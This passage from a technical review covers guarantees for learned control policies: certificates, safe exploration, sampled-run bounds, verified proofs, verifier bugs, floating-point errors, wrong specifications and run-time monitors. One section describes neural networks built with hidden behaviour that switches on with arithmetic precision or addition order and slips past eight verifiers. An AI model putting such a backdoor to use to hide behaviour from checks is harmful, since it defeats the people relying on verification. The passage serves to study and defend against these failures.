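where the policy chooses a between 0 and 0.6, m and k are unknown constants, and W is random noise, uniform between −0.75 and 0.25. The walk starts between 2 and 3, has to reach 90 or more, and stops if it falls below 0. For k = 1 and m between 0.25 and 0.5, their program finds a certificate for a success probability of at least 0.9 with the constant action a = 0.6. This policy doesn't depend on m, so an engineer could use it. The task is easy, however. Even the least favourable noise moves the state up by 0.1, so every run succeeds.

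A second worked example is wrong as printed. The claim is that for k = 1 and m between −0.25 and −0.125, the state stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1 under *every* policy. The proposed certificate is V = 0.011s − m − 0.00002, which must not rise on average. But under the policy a = 0.6, the state rises by at least 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.1 per step on average, so V rises too. The claim itself is also false, because the state passes 90 in more than 99 percent of runs under this policy. Finding the mistake took one line of arithmetic, which shows a practical advantage of proofs that others can check. The mistake may be a misprint, and it does not affect the general theorem.

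The program can also find which constants are acceptable. It divides the range of constants into boxes and tries to prove for each box either that some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 or that no policy exceeds this probability. If neither proof succeeds, it splits the box. With k fixed at 1 and m between −1 and 1, the program classified at least 87.5 percent of the range in 83 seconds with the solver Z3 and in 154 seconds with MathSAT5. On another version of the walk, neither solver reached 87.5 percent within 15 minutes. The method requires polynomial dynamics, and all the experiments use this one-dimensional walk.

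### Learning the error bound while staying safe

These methods assume that the engineer already has a bound on the error or a range for the constants. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) learn the error bound from data, and the bound can differ from state to state. They consider deterministic systems for which the engineer has an approximate model, such as a pendulum model with the wrong mass. The learner can try actions and take noisy measurements of the next state.

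They represent the model's error with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given the measurements so far, the process provides an estimate μ of the next state for each state and action, and a standard deviation σ that measures the uncertainty. This uncertainty is small near the measured points and larger elsewhere. The safety proof assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within βσ of μ for all states, actions and rounds of measurement at once. βσ therefore replaces the fixed error r.

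The Lyapunov check combines this error with the allowance for a grid. At each grid point x in the region, it requires

V(μ) + L_V βσ < V(x) − Kτ,

where τ is the mesh size and K is the same constant that Žikelić and colleagues later used in their training loss. If every grid point with V ≤ c passes, all runs that start in this level set converge to the goal, with data confidence 1 − δ. There is no run-time probability because the system itself is deterministic. (As with other numerical checks, states very close to the goal need separate treatment.)

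The learning algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that is known to stabilise the system in a small region around the goal.
2. Improve the policy, with a penalty for violating the Lyapunov check.
3. Find the largest level c for which every grid point with V ≤ c passes the check. This is the certified region.
4. List the states and actions for which the next state is sure to stay in the certified region, according to the confidence bounds.
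5. Choose the pair from this list with the greatest uncertainty, drive the system to that state and try the action. Use the current policy as a backup.
6. Update the Gaussian process with the new measurement and return to step 2.

The action in step 5 may move the system away from the goal, as long as the system stays inside the certified region, from which the current policy can bring it back. The learner can therefore try actions that its policy would never choose.

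For the one-number system, suppose the estimated next state is 1.2x + u and the uncertainty βσ is 0.4x² for every action. With V = |x|, the policy u = −0.7x and a very fine grid, the check becomes 0.5|x| + 0.4x² < |x|, which passes for |x| below 1.25. From x = 1, the learner may try any action between about −2.05 and −0.35, because the next state stays within 1.25 of zero even with the largest possible error. If the new measurements reduce the uncertainty to 0.25x², the certified region grows to |x| < 2.

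Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the algorithm keeps expanding the region. After a finite number of measurements, it explores at least as much as a comparison learner that starts from the same safe set and knows V at the next state to within a chosen accuracy. This theorem assumes the learner can reach every state in the certified region. The practical version still guarantees safety but not full exploration.

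### What the confidence bounds assume

The value of β depends on an assumption about smoothness. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a known limit B on the norm of the model error, a measure of its size and of how sharply it varies. They then use

β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s is the scale of the measurement noise and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the error. With s = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, β is about 4 if B = 2 and about 12 if B = 10. The larger B would triple the margin that the Lyapunov check requires at every state.

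The data cannot confirm B. A model error with a narrow spike between two measured states would have a large norm but give the same measurements as one without the spike. Like p_min in a finite MDP, B has to come from knowledge of the system.

In the experiment, a neural network policy had to balance a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The approximate model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of convergence. The pendulum never fell during learning.

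However, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical value of β too cautious and fixed it at 2. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for every state at once. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations about 2.3 percent of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm works, but the theorem's probability of 1 − δ does not apply to the experiment.

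The safety proof holds for any model whose confidence bounds are correct, and only the exploration proof requires a Gaussian process. An engineer who uses a different model still has to justify its bounds for states that nobody has measured.

### Testing a certificate on sampled runs

A guarantee about sampled runs need not assume that the dynamics are smooth. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) assume almost nothing about the dynamics. They draw N initial states independently from a probability distribution, record the run from each for T steps, and train a neural certificate V on these runs. The conditions on the initial, unsafe and goal sets don't involve the dynamics, so only the change in V from one step to the next has to come from the data.

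Because the runs are finite, the conditions can be weaker than usual. For safety, V may rise, as long as it cannot climb from its initial level to its unsafe level within T steps. If these levels are 0 and 5 and T is 100, V may rise by anything less than 0.05 per step. For reachability, V must fall fast enough to reach the goal level within T steps.

The guarantee concerns the probability ε that a *new* run violates the conditions. The violation rate in the training runs would be a misleading estimate of ε because the certificate was fitted to those runs. Rickard and colleagues instead use the scenario approach, a theory of how well solutions based on samples carry over to new samples. The key quantity in this approach is the compression size k, the number of training runs that would be enough to produce the same certificate.

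A standard bound of this type follows from a short argument. Any given set of k runs determines a certificate without reference to the other N − k runs. If that certificate fails on new runs with a probability above ε, the chance that it passes all the other N − k runs is less than (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are C(N, k) ways to choose k runs out of N, and k can take N values from 0 to N − 1. Dividing δ equally among these values gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

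ε ≤ 1 − (δ / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)).

For N = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 0.01, the probability that a new run violates the conditions is at most 4.1 percent. If k is 50, the bound is about 20 percent. The engineer learns k only after training, so the strength of the guarantee is unknown beforehand. The formula does not include the number of state variables, although a complicated system may lead to a larger k.

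δ refers to the training data, and ε refers to the initial state of the new run. In a deterministic system, a bad initial state fails every time. With ε = 4.1 percent, a robot might fail from every point in a warehouse corner that contains 4.1 percent of its starting positions. This may be acceptable if its starting positions vary as they did in the data. If someone moves its charger to that corner, the robot will start there more often, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

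Testing a fixed policy directly gives a stronger result and needs no certificate. If all 1,000 runs are safe, the bound on the probability of an unsafe run is 0.46 percent at the same confidence. Rickard and colleagues describe direct testing as complementary to their method, which they present as a first step towards designing controllers with such certificates. Controller design may turn out to be the better reason to learn a certificate, since a certificate adds little to a finite test of a finished policy.

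Conformal prediction, a general method for using past errors to bound future ones, gives a similar guarantee. The engineer keeps n runs out of training and scores each one, for example by the largest violation of the certificate's conditions along the run. A new run's score is at most the j-th smallest of these scores with probability at least j/(n + 1). With 99 runs, the new score is at most the 95th smallest with probability at least 95 percent. If the 95th smallest score is below zero, the new run satisfies the certificate's conditions with at least that probability.

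This single figure averages over both the held-out runs and the new run. In about one of every 40 sets of 99 held-out runs, the true probability for new runs is below 90 percent. The scenario bound keeps the two sources of uncertainty separate, so an engineer can require more confidence in the data without changing the definition of a successful run.

*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) extends data-driven certificates to continuous time, and *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) extends them to conditions that span several steps.

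### From sampled states to every state

A Lipschitz constant can turn a statement about most states into one about all of them. Suppose an engineer fixes V, then draws N states uniformly at random from an n-dimensional box with sides of length 1 and observes that V falls by at least m in one step from each of them. With confidence 1 − δ, the states where V falls by less than m make up at most a fraction ε ≈ ln(1/δ)/N of the box.

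Now suppose that D has Lipschitz constant K, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate. If V failed to fall at some state, it would fall by less than m at every state closer than m/K to it. These nearby states would fill at least a fraction (m/K)ⁿ of the box, even if the original state were in a corner. If (m/K)ⁿ is larger than ε, V must therefore fall everywhere in the box.

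The number of samples needed grows quickly with the dimension. For m/K = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the engineer needs about 46,000 samples with two state variables, 460 million with four and 4.6 trillion with six. Rickard and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method that samples states, because its guarantees scale exponentially with the dimension of the sampled space. Their own bound avoids this growth because it allows a small share of runs to fail.

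It is usually harder to extend a guarantee from sampled runs to every initial state. If one step can increase the distance between two states by 10 percent, 100 steps can increase it by a factor of almost 14,000, so a safe run is little evidence that runs from nearby states are safe. This is less of a problem if the policy makes nearby runs converge.

Both cases require a Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics. Samples can show that a proposed constant is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the dynamics may change more sharply between the sampled states.

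## What does a proved guarantee still take on trust?

An engineer who assumes a Lipschitz constant for unknown dynamics at least has to write the number down. Other assumptions behind a certificate are easier to overlook. A certified policy behaves as stated only if all of the following are true:

1. The theorem that links the certificate's conditions to the specification is correct.
2. The verifier's code really checks those conditions.
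3. The verifier's arithmetic is exact, or its rounding errors have proven bounds.
4. The network on the robot computes the same outputs as the network that the verifier checked, or close enough.
5. The real system stays within the model's stated error.
6. The specification describes what people need.

The previous section dealt with the fifth. The others can fail even when the model is perfect.

### Wrong theorems and machine-checked proofs

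*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists errors in reinforcement learning similar to the false safety theorem that So, Clark and Fan refuted. One peer-reviewed paper from 2012 needed an erratum because a main result was wrong, later researchers found that another paper's central proof was invalid, and the first edition of a standard textbook had a major gap.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Isabelle, Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean are the best known. Users rely on the kernel, a small core program that must approve each theorem, so a bug in the surrounding tools can make a proof fail but can't get a false theorem accepted.

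The basic algorithms for MDPs are value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to improve an estimate of the optimal values, and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *CertRL* (2020) proves in the proof assistant Coq that both converge to an optimal policy in finite MDPs, and *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) proves the same in Isabelle. Both papers cover the mathematical algorithms, which work with exact real numbers, and do not show that a particular program implements the algorithms correctly.

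Zhang gives the first machine-checked convergence proof for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from observed transitions and needs no model. The proof uses the same tools as a certificate. It takes a Lyapunov function of the error in the learned values and shows that its value zₙ satisfies

E[zₙ₊₁ | history] ≤ (1 − Tₙ)zₙ + CTₙ²,

where the positive numbers Tₙ have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one. This is almost a supermartingale, and it implies that the error tends to zero with probability 1. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for collecting data that keeps returning to every state and action without a fixed rhythm, and step sizes that shrink at a particular rate. It gives no time by which the estimates are accurate. It also covers only the mathematical algorithm. The Lean proof runs to roughly 10,000 lines, and about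 1,000 of them establish a single formula for a conditional expectation that most papers would use without comment.

In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) verified value iteration, policy iteration and two faster variants in Isabelle and extracted executable code from the proofs. They also repaired a textbook proof for one of the variants, and had to change the last step of that algorithm before they could prove that its output was near-optimal.

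The verified programs compute with exact fractions, which grow longer with every iteration. Ordinary floating-point numbers are much faster but lose the guarantee. To keep both speed and the guarantee, an unverified program does all the iterations quickly, and the verified program then does one more. If that exact step changes every value by less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), the resulting policy is within ε of optimal, wherever the values came from. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0013. On 47 discounted planning problems, with limits on time and memory, no verified exact algorithm solved more than 27 on its own. With the unverified program's help, the number rose to 40. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) also produces executable code, and it uses a verified checker for the answers of an unverified linear programming solver.

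These proofs concern reward in an MDP with known probabilities (or, for Q-learning, in the limit of infinite data), and none shows that a policy is safe.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier's soundness proof covers its algorithm, but the program that implements the algorithm can have bugs. These are hard to find because when one verifier reports success on a difficult problem and the others time out, nobody knows the right answer. At a 2023 competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of one benchmark. The organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver.

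In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for verifiers with known answers. They trained 26 small neural networks to classify randomly generated lists and grids of numbers, but to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance. The training also made those inputs hard to find with the usual searches. This produced 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. A verifier that declares any of these cases safe has a bug.

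Three of the four verifiers tested had bugs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On three networks, Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 cases. Its developers suspect the connection to an external optimiser, but the exact cause is unknown. The other two tools failed on the same two networks because both used the same software package to compute bounds. The package assumed that two settings of a pooling layer were always equal, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they differed. Its developers have since fixed this. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the bug, since they agreed on some of the wrong answers.

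No tool made a false claim on the fully connected ReLU networks, the type most often used for certificates, but the tools rarely reached any verdict on those cases. A verifier bug that affects only a few networks is also more likely to matter in a train-and-check loop than in a single test, because the loop keeps proposing networks until the verifier accepts one.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

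One way to reduce what must be trusted is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program checks. Then neither the search for the certificate nor the search for the proof has to be reliable. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on this approach. A language model proposes a certificate as a formula and, if the system needs one, a policy. A program then turns the certificate's conditions into separate statements to prove and discards candidates that fail on sampled states. It sends each remaining statement to either SMT solvers or Lean, and Lean also receives any statement the solvers can't decide.

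The language model also writes the Lean proofs, but it is not allowed to change the statement it has to prove. An audit rejects proofs that leave gaps or add axioms. When a proof fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. In one example, the first two attempts failed because of a missing lemma and a mismatched argument, and Lean accepted the third.

A sound checker checks both the certificates and the proofs here, so a bad proposal for either only wastes time. Cao, Song and colleagues also prove in Lean that the certificate conditions imply stability or safety, which addresses the risk of a wrong theorem.

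LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems it was tested on. A single proposal without feedback was enough for 63. The method verified 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. A comparison with five existing methods covered the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. Together, the existing methods verified 19 under their own conditions, some of which allowed a numerical tolerance or left out the area around the goal. Only 11 of those certificates passed under the exact conditions, while LLM2Cert verified 40 systems under the exact conditions.

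Using an untrusted proposer is justified only if the checker is sound, and here SMT solvers, which are large programs, still do most of the checking. The 81 certificates produced 296 statements, of which SMT solvers settled 253 and Lean settled 43, so 52 of the certificates depend entirely on the solvers' code being correct. When Cao, Song and colleagues sent every statement to Lean instead, it proved all the conditions for 64 of the 81 certificates. These certificates are short formulas, which are much easier to reason about than a neural network with thousands of weights.

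### When rounding removes the margin

Most verifiers prove their results for exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers. Single precision, the usual format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a decrease of 10⁻⁹ from 1 rounds to no decrease.

Rounding can change what the system does. For example, the system x′ = 1.2x + u, where x′ is the next state, has the policy u = −0.200000001x and the target |x| ≤ 1. In exact arithmetic, x′ = 0.999999999x, so V = |x| is a valid certificate because it falls by more than 10⁻⁹ at every state outside the target. A run from 1.25 reaches the target after about 220 million steps. In single precision, the policy's output at 1.25 rounds to exactly −0.25. The next state is then 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, so the system stays at 1.25 and never reaches the target.

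An extra margin covers rounding error, just as it covers an error in the model. For states up to 2 in this example, rounding changes the action by less than 10⁻⁷, so a margin of that size would have been enough.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can be exploited. They searched for inputs that contradicted one verifier's claims about an existing network and constructed a network that made a second verifier give wrong results.

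Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, generalised the attack. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, it is 1. The output of a neuron that computes this sum therefore depends on the precision, and can be used to switch on hidden behaviour. They built the neuron into a classifier of handwritten digits, whose accuracy was then 98.11 percent in one precision and 0.11 percent in the other.

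The order of additions matters too, and graphics processors may add numbers in different orders. Another altered network's accuracy changed just as much depending on whether the processor handled one image at a time or ten. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision. They also missed the hardest of three that depended on order, although no computer in the study triggered it. The researchers suggest that a sound verifier would need the exact precision and order of operations used on the deployed machine, and would have to follow them.

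These networks were deliberately built to be deceptive. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the risk for ordinary networks. It examines a formally verified program for certifying that small changes to an image cannot change its classification. The program computes in exact fractions, so only rounding in the network itself could cause errors. For three normally trained networks, Murray's search found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes people normally test.

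He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but the large numbers greatly increase the rounding errors. Accuracy barely changed, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On the two other networks, similar changes made at least 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certificates false.

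Murray guards against rounding error by computing a bound on it and requiring the network to pass by more than that bound. His check rejected every false certificate he had found. He verified the theory in Rocq, but not the Python program that applies it.

Ideally, a tool would verify the code that runs on the robot. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested whether general software verifiers can do this. One of their examples is the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. They gave eight verifiers 912 such problems in C. On average, the tools answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. Roughly one wrong answer for every four correct ones is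 too many for a safety check, so a generous margin is the more practical protection for now.

### Proving the wrong specification

A proof assistant can confirm that a policy meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. For example, Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. They print the formula as "always busy implies not inside", without brackets. By the usual convention, "always" applies only to the word next to it, so the formula means that if the room is busy at every moment, the robot does not *start* inside it. A robot that starts elsewhere and walks into a meeting satisfies this. The intended formula is "always (busy implies not inside)". A reader can work this out from the surrounding text, but a program would use the formula as printed.

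The sets in a specification can be wrong as well, even when every step of the proof is correct. In one of the LLM2Cert examples, the state has two coordinates, every run starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂² proves that no run leaves the disc of radius 1 around the origin, so none enters the unsafe set. Suppose the designer chose too small an initial set, and someone starts the system at (0.9, 2). This state is safe, but the policy moves the system to the right, and it enters the unsafe set within 0.1 units of time.

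Leaving a hazard out of the unsafe set can be just as bad. Under this policy, every run from the initial set settles at the origin, so if an unlisted obstacle were there, the certified policy would hit it every time.

People can look for such mistakes, but more computation won't find them. A simple test is to write down a few clearly unacceptable runs and confirm that the specification rejects each one. A run in which the robot walks into a busy conference room would have exposed the missing brackets.

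### What run-time monitoring can add

A monitor is a program that compares the running system's behaviour with the proof's assumptions. It can check whether the run started in the initial set, whether each new state lies within the model's error bound, and whether the certificate fell as required. In the earlier example of a safety filter with a wrong coefficient, the model predicted a next state of 2 but the system moved to 2.2. A monitor would detect this after one step, while the system was still well short of the unsafe states at 3. It could also detect the run that rounding had stopped at 1.25, because V would stay constant when it should fall by about 0.001 over a million steps.

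In a random system, a single rise in the certificate doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the certificate only has to fall on average. But the maximal inequality provides a test. For the random walk that starts at 1, V = 2^(s−1) starts at 1 and reaches 128 at state 8. If the model is right, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/128. A monitor that raises an alarm at state 8, two steps from the unsafe state, therefore has a false alarm rate below 1 percent. If the true odds were reversed, so that the walk moved up 70 percent of the time, 57 percent of runs would set off the alarm and the rest would reach the target first.

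An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act and a safe action to take. With the weak motor from the earlier example, no action can bring the state back once it passes 2.5, so an alarm at 2.6 comes too late. The fallback needs its own guarantee, which may depend on the same faulty model.

Like a simulation, a runtime monitor can't show what will happen after the steps it has observed. It also depends on its sensors and code working correctly. If it uses the same specification as the proof, it will fail to detect any obstacle which that specification leaves out.
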